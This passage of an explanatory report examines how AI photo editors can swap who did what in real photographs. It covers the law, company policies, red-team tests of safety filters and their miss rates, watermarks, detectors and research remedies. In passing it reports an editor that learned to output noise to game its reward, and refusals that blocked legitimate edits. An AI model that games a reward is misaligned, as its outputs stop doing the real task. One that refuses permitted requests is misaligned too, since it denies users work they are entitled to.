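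The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such intimate images, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. Dan needs a remedy that fast, but he can't use this one because he is fully clothed and the picture isn't sexual.

Minnesota's law has the same limitation. Lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1, and xAI, which makes Grok, has so far failed to block it in court (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Legislators can agree to ban fake nudes because hardly anyone defends them. A general ban on false pictures of clothed people would also cover satire, film scenes and honest mistakes.

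As originally adopted, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative tools to mark the output in a form that software can detect, regardless of nudity or intent. It exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially change the original. A toolmaker might say that this exemption covers brightening, but an edit that shows Dan pushing someone when it was Ana who did it clearly changes the original.

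Under a separate duty, those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did. The definition covers realistic but false images of real people or events, so Dan's picture probably qualifies. But the Act excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so Clara wouldn't have to label her post, while a newspaper generally would. Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and an amendment that year changed parts of the Act's timetable. Neither duty gives Dan compensation or a right to have the picture removed.

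The Danish government's proposal, published in 2025, fits Dan's case best. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, even if the imitations weren't sexual or malicious, with exceptions for satire and parody. Clara could argue that her picture was an edited photograph of Dan and not an imitation, but the AI editor had redrawn his body to show him doing something he never did. Whether Dan can rely on the proposal depends on what the Danish parliament enacts, and it would protect him only in Denmark.

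## What do the safeguards in editing tools catch, and what do they miss?

The safeguards in AI image editors stop most requests for banned content, such as sexual images of real people, but they can easily miss a false picture produced by a harmless request. When Clara asked an editor to brighten her photograph and the result showed Dan doing the pushing, her request broke no rule and the picture contained no nudity or gore. The editor might have added an invisible mark, but it would show only that an AI tool had processed the picture. Most of the figures on how well these safeguards work come from OpenAI's tests, which count violations of company rules rather than false pictures.

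### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's current rules come close to covering Dan's picture. The *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid defamation, harassment and using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule doesn't mention intent, so it could apply to Clara even though she didn't know her picture was false.

An older, stricter rule in OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025, last updated on 22 July) told users not to edit images of any real person without "explicit consent". Taken literally, that would have banned brightening a photograph of a crowd unless everyone in it had consented. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, which lists the company's current documents, doesn't include this guidance, so the rule may have lapsed.

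Google's rules depend more on intent. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) bans harassment and forbids impersonating someone without disclosure "in order to deceive". Clara wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Google's undated help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives using someone's image without their consent as an example of suspected misuse, but doesn't explain how Google would know whether the person had agreed.

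Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, also undated, Gemini should not produce inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's "health, safety, or finances". The list leaves out reputation. Dan could argue that losing his wages harmed his finances, but Google's examples are bad medical information, erroneous disaster alerts and inaccurate news about ongoing violence, which suggests it had other problems in mind.

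xAI's recent rules concentrate on sexual images. On 9 January 2026, two days after the shooting of Renee Good and the fake "unmasking" of the agent, the company limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) links the change to widespread anger over sexualised images of real women and children. Five days later xAI announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company's acceptable use policy of 14 August 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and other edits that put them in a sexual context.

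Removing a mask from a fully clothed man breaks none of those rules. An older version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 2 January 2025, prohibited users from misleading people about the nature and source of images. That rule would cover someone who knowingly passed off the invented face as a photograph, but probably not someone who believed that Grok had revealed his real face.

On paper, Luma AI, a smaller company, has a broader ban. Its undated *Content Policy* prohibits "Deepfakes Without Consent" as a separate category from sexual images.

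The rules on children, public figures and violence are more specific. Several of OpenAI's come from its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, published on 25 March 2025, when ChatGPT gained its built-in image editor.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Pictures of adults allowed, with an opt-out (March 2025) | No separate rule, but no impersonation intended to deceive (December 2024) |
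| Minors | No edits of realistic photographs of children at launch (March 2025); no sexualising, endangering or shaming of minors (November 2026) | No content that exploits or sexualises children (undated) |
| Violent scenes | Generally allowed in art and fiction, but not realistic graphic violence in some contexts (March 2025) | No excessive blood or gratuitous violence, real or fictional (undated) |
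| Degrading scenes | No harassment, intimidation or defamation (November 2026) | No harassment, bullying or insults (December 2024) |

OpenAI built a classifier to enforce its launch ban on editing photographs of children. It sorted uploads into realistic adults, realistic children and neither, and counted any picture with both an adult and a child as a picture of a child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children but only about 78% of the realistic pictures of adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to classify doubtful cases as children. The ban would therefore have blocked many edits of street photographs with a child in the background, including harmless ones. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 system cards for image models mentions the ban, so it is unclear whether it still applies.

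### Why they allow edits of real people

With its DALL·E models, OpenAI tried to prevent any picture of a public figure. In the March 2025 addendum, OpenAI says it dropped this approach to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

The company's head of model behaviour gave further reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post from the week of the launch. The post argues that staff at AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create, and that people thinking about the worst case can easily overlook a tool's small everyday benefits. OpenAI didn't want to decide who was important enough to count as a public figure, so it set up an opt-out list. Its older model had refused requests such as making a person heavier, which implied something offensive about being heavy.

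Refusing more requests can block acceptable edits as well as banned ones. In the March 2025 tests, outside experts tried to get the editor to produce banned pictures. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other filters, raised the share of tests with no banned picture from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system carried out from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts closer to everyday use, the refusals made little difference to either figure.

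These are good arguments for allowing satire and harmless edits, but they have little to do with Clara. She wanted an accurate picture, and she loses no creative freedom if the editor can't replace Ana with Dan. A company could let people make openly fictional pictures of politicians and still hold a request like "brighten this" to a higher standard of accuracy.

### What the filters test

OpenAI has published the most detail about how its filters work. In ChatGPT Images 2.5 (system card dated 8 September 2026), a language model checks each request against the company's policies and can refuse it before any image is generated. Another model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies and the user's intent, then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and later checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also analyses the upload and the request together to look for malicious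 edits, which could catch someone who uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for a gun to be added to the person's hand.

Clara's edit would probably pass every check. "Brighten this" is a harmless request, and both the original and the result show a shove without blood. A filter could flag the result only by detecting that a different person was now doing the shoving, and the system card doesn't describe any such comparison between the two images.

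Google's ban on gratuitous violence covers real events as well as fictional ones, so Gemini might refuse to brighten a genuine photograph of a bloody assault. The same rule wouldn't block a bloodless edit that falsely shows someone else as the attacker.

An earlier test shows how much each check contributes. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, reports that the company gave the model 3,112 prompts designed to produce banned pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of those the filters would have caught.

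| Check | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Request check alone | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check alone | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it draws, it produced banned pictures 6.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% without thinking mode. But the request check missed more than half of the banned pictures that thinking mode still produced. Those prompts were written to cause trouble, whereas an accidental misattribution can begin with a request that contains no warning sign, so the request check is likely to do even worse in such cases.

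After both checks, about 99% of the prompts in each mode produced an output that OpenAI counts as safe, meaning that the filters caught the picture or the grader found no violation in it. If the test had included Clara's request, the picture of Dan would almost certainly have counted as safe.

The results for Images 2.5 vary by type of content. The table covers GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, again with prompts designed to break the rules. The last column shows the share of all unsafe results, blocked or shown, that reached the user.

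| Category | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe results missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Political | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% |
| Other, including fabricated depictions of real people | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |

The filters caught every unsafe result on extremism and nearly every one on sexual content, which is usually visible in the picture. They did worst on wrongdoing, where the harm may depend more on context. This is weak evidence that filters work less well when the harm depends on facts the picture doesn't show, because the percentages suggest that only about seven unsafe pictures got through in the wrongdoing category. The "other" category comes closest to misattributed actions, but it also includes religious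 figures and attempts to get round the rules, so there is no separate figure for false pictures of real people.

Google publishes less about its filters. Google (2026), an update on responsible AI, describes safety filters that work outside the model and can screen out or redirect harmful content. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the February model card for Nano Banana 2, lists safety policies on child abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexual content and bad medical advice, but none on false pictures of what someone did.

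The same card does list two faults that could cause such pictures. The model occasionally confuses left and right, and people don't always look the same after an edit. Google lists both as quality problems, alongside blurry small text. That is reasonable for harmless edits, but in a photograph of a fight, confusing left and right could make the victim look like the attacker. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for the newer Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026, so these faults may have become rarer.

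### What a provenance mark proves

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record indicating that someone made or edited a picture with AI. OpenAI's pictures carry both. The signed record, known as Content Credentials, is attached to the file and can include which tool created or changed the file and when. It follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The toolmaker signs the record with a digital key, which lets checking software detect tampering.

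The watermark is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI adopted in May 2026. It changes the picture's pixels too slightly for people to see, but in a pattern that detection software can recognise. It holds less information than Content Credentials but is harder to lose. The EU's labelling rules require marks that software can read.

OpenAI has become more careful about what a positive result means. When it launched a public checking tool in May, it told users that if the tool found either mark, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools", as quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026). By November, OpenAI had changed its help page to say that a mark indicates processing by one of its tools, but can't show whether that tool generated the picture or edited it, or how much it changed.

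The November wording is much better for edited photographs. Someone who read the May version could have concluded that a marked picture of a fight was entirely made up, when the fight was real and only the attacker's identity was false.

Suppose that Clara used ChatGPT and that nothing has removed the marks. The checker would then give these results:

| Picture | Does it show who pushed Ben? | Does the checker find a mark? |
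|---|---|---|
| The witness's original | Yes | No |
| A brightened copy showing Ana | Yes | Yes |
| A brightened copy showing Dan | No | Yes |
| The false scene made with another company's tool | No | No |

The watermark doesn't distinguish the true brightened copy from the false one. If Clara's editor had worked perfectly, Ana could still have pointed to the watermark and claimed that AI had invented the push.

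The marks also leave out the user's name and instruction, so Dan couldn't learn from them what Clara had asked for, as with the altered frame of Alex Pretti.

Content Credentials could help more if they were attached to the original photograph. Some camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to certify where their pictures come from. If the witness's camera had signed the photograph, Dan could show that the file came from that camera and compare it with Clara's version. Unlike a mark on the edited copy, the comparison would clear him by showing that Ana did the pushing.

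### What gets lost on the way to the viewer

Many viewers never learn that a picture carries a mark. Screenshots, file conversion and social media platforms can all remove Content Credentials. SynthID often survives a screenshot, but heavier compression or cropping can make it undetectable. A picture of a fight may go through several phones and apps before it reaches Dan's employer, so the most widely seen copy may be the hardest to check.

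A picture isn't necessarily genuine just because the checker finds nothing. OpenAI warns developers that the mark may have degraded or that the picture may come from an older model. According to its help page, the company doesn't mark pictures that outside developers make with two older models, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, because it plans to retire them soon. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that the checker also doesn't cover other companies' pictures. Someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try several checkers, and some tools add no marks.

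Even an intact mark is invisible to a person scrolling through a feed. To find it, Dan's employer would have to suspect the picture, find the right checker and upload a copy. OpenAI tells customers that these marks don't replace visible labels.

Checks also tend to come late. Briceño found Google's watermark in the Pretti frame only after the picture had spread across several platforms. Fact-checkers are sometimes quicker. Lead Stories ran the sharpened picture of the Fairford suspects through OpenAI's checker and published the result on the day the post appeared. But somebody still had to notice the picture, and a fact-check may not reach people who have already seen it.

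Platforms could check pictures as users upload them. OpenAI offers software for this, currently free within usage limits, and a platform could use it to label Clara's post before anyone saw it. But photographs that were only brightened with ChatGPT would get the same label. If most of those were accurate, viewers would soon ignore the label. A link to the original photograph would be more useful, but platforms usually don't have the original.

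### Detectors and small edits

Detectors look for signs of AI in the picture itself, so they don't need a company to have marked it, but they have trouble with small edits to people. *Multiverse Through Deepfakes* (Gupta, 2025) tested this with MultiFakeVerse, a collection of about 758,000 altered images made from about 87,000 originals.

Vision-language models generated ideas for the changes in this collection and helped to make them. Some changes affect a person, an object or the whole scene, while others combine a change to a person with one to an object or the scene. The collection is unusually relevant to misattributed actions because it includes changes to what somebody is doing or how they interact with an object. Earlier collections mostly contained face swaps and edits confined to one part of the picture.

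Gupta found that leading deepfake detectors and human viewers both struggled to recognise the altered pictures. One likely reason is that developers had trained many detectors on older kinds of fakes. A detector trained to look for the edges of a pasted face may miss a change in the position of a man's arm.

The edits in MultiFakeVerse were deliberate, but that probably matters little here, because a detector analyzes only the pixels. The study's age matters more, because editing tools and detectors have both changed a lot since June 2025, when it was released. It is good evidence that detectors are weak at catching small changes to people, but it can't show how often a current detector would miss one.

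Detectors have also caught some altered photographs. In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, someone altered an Associated Press photograph so that three Secret Service agents seemed to be smiling as they led him away. Posts used the picture to suggest that the shooting was staged. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM ran this picture and a face-swapped one of the politician Sonia Gandhi through a detector from the nonprofit TrueMedia, which flagged both.

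TrueMedia's tool combined models that judged whether AI had generated a picture with others that looked for small altered areas. The nonprofit still told BOOM that edited photographs were harder to detect than fully generated ones because the changes are often subtle. Two correct answers are weak evidence of a detector's overall accuracy, and detectors have had mixed results in more recent cases. Hive's detector was right about the sharpened picture of immigration officers in Biddeford in July 2026, but another website gave the fake make-up scene with Arsen Ostrovsky a 0% chance of being AI-generated.

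Even a fairly accurate detector can raise many false alarms when most photographs are genuine. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs, 50 of them altered, and its detector catches 80% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 40 altered photographs and about 48 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. It would also miss ten altered photographs.

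A correct warning wouldn't necessarily help Dan either. Many editors redraw the whole frame, so a detector may correctly find signs of AI in the car park, the supermarket and everyone's clothes, and the newsroom still wouldn't know that the software had changed the attacker. A detector that highlights altered areas works best when an editor has left the rest of the photograph unchanged.

### Where Dan can complain

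Dan can report the picture to the company that made the editing tool, but the company may not be able to do much. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), last updated on 4 May, OpenAI promises to review reports from users and outsiders "as quickly as possible" but gives no deadline. Staff may look at the picture, and the company can warn the user, close the account or stop people from sharing the content through its own services.

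These measures suit someone who deliberately made a fake. In Dan's case, OpenAI would punish Clara for its own software's mistake, and her post would stay online because it is on another company's platform. His report could still help if it led OpenAI to investigate the fault. He should include the original photograph, because a reviewer who saw only the edited picture couldn't tell that it shows the wrong man.

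Google also lets people report Gemini's output and request its removal under Google's policies or the law. Its enforcement page describes an appeal process for users who have lost access to their accounts, but none for people whose complaints Google has rejected.

The opt-out OpenAI offered at its March 2025 launch wouldn't help Dan. It was for public figures, whom the model could draw from a name alone. ChatGPT could draw Dan only from a photograph, and Clara had uploaded one.

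xAI has a much faster route for intimate images. According to xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), published in May, people can report such a picture without having an account. The company promises to remove it from Grok within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell them the outcome. Dan is fully clothed in Clara's picture, so he doesn't qualify. If she had used Grok, he could try its general "Report Issue" button, which appeared in xAI's January 2025 policy without any promised deadline. But he would need access to the picture in Grok, and he might have only a copy from social media.

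Dan should therefore start with Clara and the platform that hosts her post, since either can take it down. Copies on other people's accounts would need separate requests. Before asking, he should save a copy of the post and its address, because he may need them to find other copies or to show his employer what happened.

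## Can a tool prevent or catch a swapped role before the image is used?

Editing tools could prevent some swapped roles and catch many of the others before anyone posts the picture, but the tested methods still leave some errors. Retraining editing tools on mirrored pictures barely improved their edits. Marking each person in the photograph and using a second model to check who is doing what in the result both look more promising. Much of this evidence comes from synthetic pictures, and none comes from pictures that harmed anyone. Most of the documented harms began with AI enhancement, where a tool would do better to leave an unreadable face or object unchanged.

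### Training on mirrored pictures

Zhang and colleagues used the mirrored training pictures described earlier both to test where the bias comes from and as a possible remedy. The table shows how FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image changed after 10,000 steps of this training. Layout bias is the homogenization score for pictures generated from text, and lower is better.

| Measure | FLUX-dev before | FLUX-dev after | Qwen-Image before | Qwen-Image after |
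|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout bias, pictures from text | 88.8 | 47.4 | 91.6 | 50.8 |
| Editing accuracy, Aligned | 84.3% | 87.0% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| Editing accuracy, Reverse | 76.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% | 80.1% |

Layout bias fell by almost half, but the swap rate for Reverse edits only fell from 23.2% to 20.5% for FLUX-dev and from 21.2% to 19.9% for Qwen-Image. Each score is based on about 1,100 cases, so chance alone could explain either drop in the swap rate. All four editing scores went up, so the improvement was probably real but small. The training didn't make the pictures worse, and human raters gave both models slightly higher overall marks afterwards.

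A likely reason for the difference is that the training removed a bad habit without teaching the skill that editing requires. When drawing a physician and a nurse from text, a model can put either of them on the left, but when editing a photograph, it has to find the physician and make that person wave. The mirrored examples didn't train this skill because they were captioned pictures, not edits. Training on real edits, with the same "before" and "after" pictures paired with instructions in both word orders, would be closer to the task.

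### Naming the people later

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. A diffusion model sets the layout in its first few steps, so they started with a prompt that didn't specify who the people were, such as "two people in a park", and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" soon after. On FLUX-dev, layout bias dropped from 89.9 to 21.8 when they switched at step 2, so the share of pictures with the favoured arrangement fell from 95% to 61%. With the man and woman in the opposite order, bias dropped from 85.0 to 15.7. Switching at step 5 only reduced the scores to about 40.

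All of these pictures were generated from text alone, and the same trick could easily make photo edits worse. For the instruction "the nurse is saluting and the physician is waving", the neutral version would be "one person is saluting and the other is waving". The editor would start drawing the salute before it was given the names, which might then come too late to move the salute to the right person. If the editor placed the salute at random and the names never corrected it, half of the edits would be swapped, compared with 23.2% of FLUX-dev's Reverse edits without the trick. An even split is a good result when either arrangement is acceptable, but only one arrangement is correct in an edit.

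A simpler tool could locate the people in the photograph and reorder the instruction to name them from left to right before passing it to the editor. In the benchmark, every editor made fewer swaps when the instruction used that order. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an automatic version, which would sometimes mistake one person for another. Reordering is also awkward when one person acts on the other. If Ben is on the left and Ana is pushing him, the new instruction has to be "Ben is being pushed by Ana", and some models misread passive sentences.

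### Marking who does what

An editing tool is less likely to make a mistake if the user can point to the people as well as describe them. *OneHOI* (Hoe, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) rebuilds FLUX.1 Kontext around this idea. The user specifies a person, an action and an object, such as "person, feed, dog", and can draw boxes around the person and the object. The system labels each term with its role, its box and the interaction it belongs to, so that "person 1 chases the dog" stays separate from "person 2 holds the cat".

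It then adds a mask to the attention calculation:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 for a permitted connection and minus infinity for a forbidden one, which removes the forbidden connection's influence. The term for the person can affect only the person's box, the term for the object only the object's box, and the term for the action both boxes. OneHOI therefore cuts stray connections, whereas MultiCompose, described earlier, weakens them. But patches of the picture can still exchange information with each other, so one person's features could reach another's face.

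OneHOI did better than the other models, but its results were still poor by a newspaper's standards. On 100 requested changes of action, without boxes, it scored 0.596 out of 1 for producing the requested action with the requested object, as measured by an automatic detector. Nano Banana scored 0.530, Qwen-Image-Edit 0.460 and the original Kontext 0.328. OneHOI scored slightly lower with boxes, at 0.570. Its score fell to 0.329 when one edit had to change two or three interactions at once. On these harder edits, the components that keep roles and interactions apart raised a combined score for action and identity only from 0.423 to 0.435.

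These scores measure whether the action appeared, but don't separately count actions given to the wrong person. The tests also involved people and objects, such as someone riding a skateboard, rather than one person shoving another. In principle, Ana could be marked as the person pushing and Ben as the person she pushes, but that would need its own test. Training data may also be an obstacle. Hoe and colleagues had to discard about 90% of the candidates for their collection of 44,000 edits, mostly because the action was wrong or somebody's appearance had changed.

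Marking also does nothing for a request like Clara's. She asked for a brighter photograph, so there was no action to attach to anyone.

### Rewarding only the requested change

A more relevant method for Clara's edit is to train the editor to leave alone whatever the user didn't mention. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, published in October, did this with a method called ARRO. For each photograph and instruction, the editor produces 16 versions. A vision-language model compares each one with the original and lists the requested changes that are missing and the visible changes that nobody requested. A language model merges these lists into a shared checklist, and the vision-language model goes through every version again with that checklist. Each version $i$ then receives two rewards:

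$$r_i^{(1)} = -(\text{requested changes missing}), \qquad r_i^{(2)} = -(\text{unrequested changes}).$$

Training makes the better versions in each group more likely. If the instruction is "make the man on the left wave" and the woman on the right waves, both rewards should fall, because the man isn't waving and the woman is. For changes of action, the rules for writing the training instructions include a "correct subject" check that the right person or animal performs the action. In Clara's case, a new man doing the pushing would count as an unrequested change.

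ARRO raised FLUX.1 Kontext's average score on four benchmarks from 5.21 to 5.88 out of 10, and its score on a set of 50 action changes from 5.76 to 6.69. Pixels outside the target object also changed 8.4% less. But most of the improvement came from following instructions better. The score for preserving the rest of the picture was 8.36 before training and 8.31 after, so it is unclear how much ARRO would have helped Dan.

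Training required both rewards. With only the first, the editor changed too much and its average score dropped to 4.09. With only the second, it learned to produce visual noise, for which the vision-language model listed no unrequested changes.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often the wrong person performed the action, before or after training. They also limited every training instruction to a single target and rejected wording such as "both" or "and". The editor's training therefore included no instructions like "the physician is waving and the nurse is saluting", the kind that produces swaps in OTS-Bench.

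### Can a second model spot the swap?

If the editor can't be trusted, a tool could have a vision-language model check the picture before showing it to the user. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested whether such models can tell who is doing what to whom, using 192 generated pictures that each showed a man in red and a man in blue. The 12 actions included pushing, kicking, carrying and feeding.

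The researchers paired the pictures with sentences in English, German, Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Bangla. Half of the sentences matched the picture and half reversed the roles. Some named the agent first ("red pushes blue") and others the patient ("blue is pushed by red"). Eight open models had to say who was acting in the picture, who was acting in the sentence, and whether the sentence matched the picture. The table gives some of the worst results. Guessing would score 50%.

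| Model | Sentences | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese, patient first | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Japanese, agent first | 99.0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turkish, agent first | 99.0% | 100% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turkish, patient first | 99.0% | 100% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | German, patient first | 99.4% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
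| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | German, patient first | 100% | 15.6% | 6.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 mostly misread German sentences that name the person acted on first, probably because they treated the first person mentioned as the one acting. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B often failed to detect mismatches between the picture and the sentence, even though they could interpret each one separately.

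One reason is that these models tend to answer yes. On the Japanese sentences in the table, InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4% of the correct descriptions and 90.3% of the reversed ones. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted about 71% of the reversed Japanese sentences, a figure inferred from its reported accuracy and share of yes answers. A judge with this bias would approve nearly every correct edit, so it would appear to work well while missing most swaps.

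A tool can avoid much of this by asking a model separate questions about the picture and the sentence, then comparing the answers outside the model. Abtahi and Maksud did this for each model, which raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on the Japanese sentences from 54.5% to 99.4%. By contrast, telling Qwen3-VL-8B to work out both roles before answering a single combined question lowered its accuracy from 62.5% to 54.2% on a set of Japanese sentences that had been difficult for the model.

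Larger models did much better. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout, InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on patient-first sentences in every language, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generally scored highly. A company that checks edits with a small, cheap model therefore faces a higher risk of error than one that uses a leading model.

The judge in OTS-Bench was also a Qwen3-VL-8B, and its prompt combined the picture and the expected roles in one question. This isn't a good reason to reject the benchmark's figures, because its instructions were in English, and none of ROLECUE's ten largest gaps between separate and combined questions involved English. Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge with human annotators. But without a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the right agent in only 4 of 24 English passive sentences, which is a reason to be careful about rewriting instructions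 in the passive, such as "Ben is being pushed by Ana".

ROLECUE's pictures are also much clearer than most photographs of a fight. Everyone wears red or blue, and human reviewers confirmed that the roles were visible. Yet InternVL3.5-8B identified the chaser in only 6.2% of the chasing scenes, so Abtahi and Maksud left those scenes out of the model's other results. A still picture of two people running may not show who is chasing whom, and a dark photograph of a shove can be just as unclear.

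Clara didn't say in her request who was pushing whom, so the tool would have no description of the roles to compare with the result. It would have to identify who is pushing in the original and in the edited picture, and warn her if the two differ. That check makes sense, but it depends on recognising Ana and Dan in a photograph that she thought was too dark.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would approve a false picture that matched a false instruction. *EviScene* (October 2026) deals with factual accuracy instead, and its list of errors includes invented actions, invented interactions and substituted identities. But a fact-checking system needs evidence about the event, and for a scuffle in a supermarket car park, the photograph itself may be the only evidence.

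### How many errors would remain in 10,000 edits?

Suppose that a tool makes $N$ edits involving two people, a share $s$ of them have swapped roles, and the judge misses a share $m$ of the swaps and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the correct edits. Then

$$\text{swaps left} = N s m, \qquad \text{false warnings} = N(1-s)f.$$

The rough average swap rate estimated earlier for Nano Banana 1 is 6%. In OTS-Bench's human-labelled sample, the judge gave the opposite label to 56 of 562 pictures with the less common label (10%) and to 30 of 1,599 with the more common one (2%). Using these as the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate is an assumption, because the sample mixes editing with generation from text and the less common label didn't always mean a swap.

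With those figures, 10,000 edits would contain 600 swaps. The judge would catch 540 and miss 60, and it would also flag 188 correct edits. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Swap rate | Missed swaps | False alarms | Swaps left | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6% | 10% | 2% | 60 | 188 |
| Judge that tends to say yes | 6% | 70% | 3% | 420 | 282 |
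| Judge that is right 99% of the time | 6% | 1% | 1% | 6 | 94 |
| Better editor, same judge | 1% | 10% | 2% | 10 | 198 |

The second row roughly matches Qwen3-VL-8B's combined answers about the Japanese sentences, and the third row roughly matches its answers about pictures alone. Changing the question could therefore matter as much as improving the editor. In the last row, so few swaps remain that more than two thirds of the warnings are false, and users might start to ignore the warnings.

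The judge's mistakes probably wouldn't be spread evenly. Blur makes it harder for the editor to place an action and harder for the judge to see where it went, so the judge may miss more swaps in the pictures that contain most of them. The calculation also leaves out pictures the judge can't classify. A tool could treat those as failures. In *Is This Edit Correct?* (June 2026), a benchmark that checks whether an edit reached the intended target, the judge must answer no if it is uncertain. In the OTS-Bench sample, flagging every unclear picture would have raised the false-alarm rate from about 2% to 8%.

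In the first example, the tool could redraw all 728 pictures it flagged. If the new versions had the same 6% swap rate, the judge would miss about four more swaps, bringing the total missed to 64. But an instruction that caused one swap may well cause another. If half of the 540 caught swaps recurred in the new versions, the total missed would be about 88, and the judge would still reject some of the new pictures.

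Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, tested a more elaborate loop that generates pictures from text, then checks and repairs them. It allowed up to five attempts and used 2.6 on average. The loop raised Qwen-Image-2512's score for object counts from 66.9 to 90.3 out of 100 and for positions from 58.1 to 92.5. The score for verbs, the closest category to actions, also improved, from 22.1 to 53.9, but remained well below the other two.

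In a controlled comparison on difficult prompts in the same study, a system that could return to any earlier picture scored 55.2, compared with 50.2 for one that always continued from the latest. This is relevant to photo editing because a failed edit can damage faces as well as roles, so a tool should normally go back to the original photograph before trying again.

### Asking, showing and refusing

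A tool could prevent some swaps more easily by asking the user a question. A tool that receives "show one of them pushing the other" could ask the user to tap the person doing the pushing, instead of defaulting to the person on its favoured side. Zhang and colleagues measured how editors guess but did not measure how well such a question works. The tool would also have to pass the tap to the editor as a marked region, as in OneHOI, because turning it back into words would allow the same binding error. If the user taps the wrong person, the image will still show the wrong person pushing.

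Showing the original beside the edited picture takes little effort, and it would have given Clara a good chance of noticing that Ana had stopped pushing. Highlighting the changes is harder. *Seeing the Edit* (November 2026) points out that instruction-driven editing can alter the surroundings as well as the target, so the differences between two pictures don't necessarily show which edit was intended. Brightening alters almost every pixel, so a map of the changes would cover Clara's whole photograph. Enlarged pairs of faces and hands, taken from the same places in both pictures, would probably be more useful.

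*Who Shaped What?* (October 2026) tested a related display, a map of people's own interactions with different parts of an edited picture. The map helped them identify the part they were discussing, but location alone didn't fully explain what the person or the AI had contributed, since one region could contain several decisions. The study was about creative credit, so it doesn't show whether people would notice if an edit moved a shove from one person to another.

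For a request like "brighten this", the safest choice is an ordinary brightness adjustment, which generates no new content and so can't replace Ana with Dan. A tool could use ordinary adjustments whenever the request concerns only light or colour. For an edit to one person, it could copy everyone else back from the original afterwards. This works well if people are standing apart, but in a shove the arms overlap and the join may show.

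None of the methods for assigning actions would have prevented the fake face given to the masked agent who shot Renee Good, because nobody had confused two people in the picture. The tool should not have generated a face to replace the mask. It could also leave a face only a dozen pixels wide, or a dark smudge in somebody's hand, unchanged and still sharpen the rest of the photograph. The TGSR upscaler handles lettering cautiously, which is some evidence that software can learn to leave unclear details alone. Faces and held objects may be harder, because a tool can't easily detect when its guess is wrong.

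Such a rule would annoy people with harmless requests. Someone restoring a blurred photograph of a grandmother may want a plausible face and know that it is a guess. The tool could ask for a clearer photograph of her, which would give the model real information about her face. But the tool couldn't easily check that the second photograph showed the same woman, and a user who wanted an invented face could switch to a tool that would draw one.
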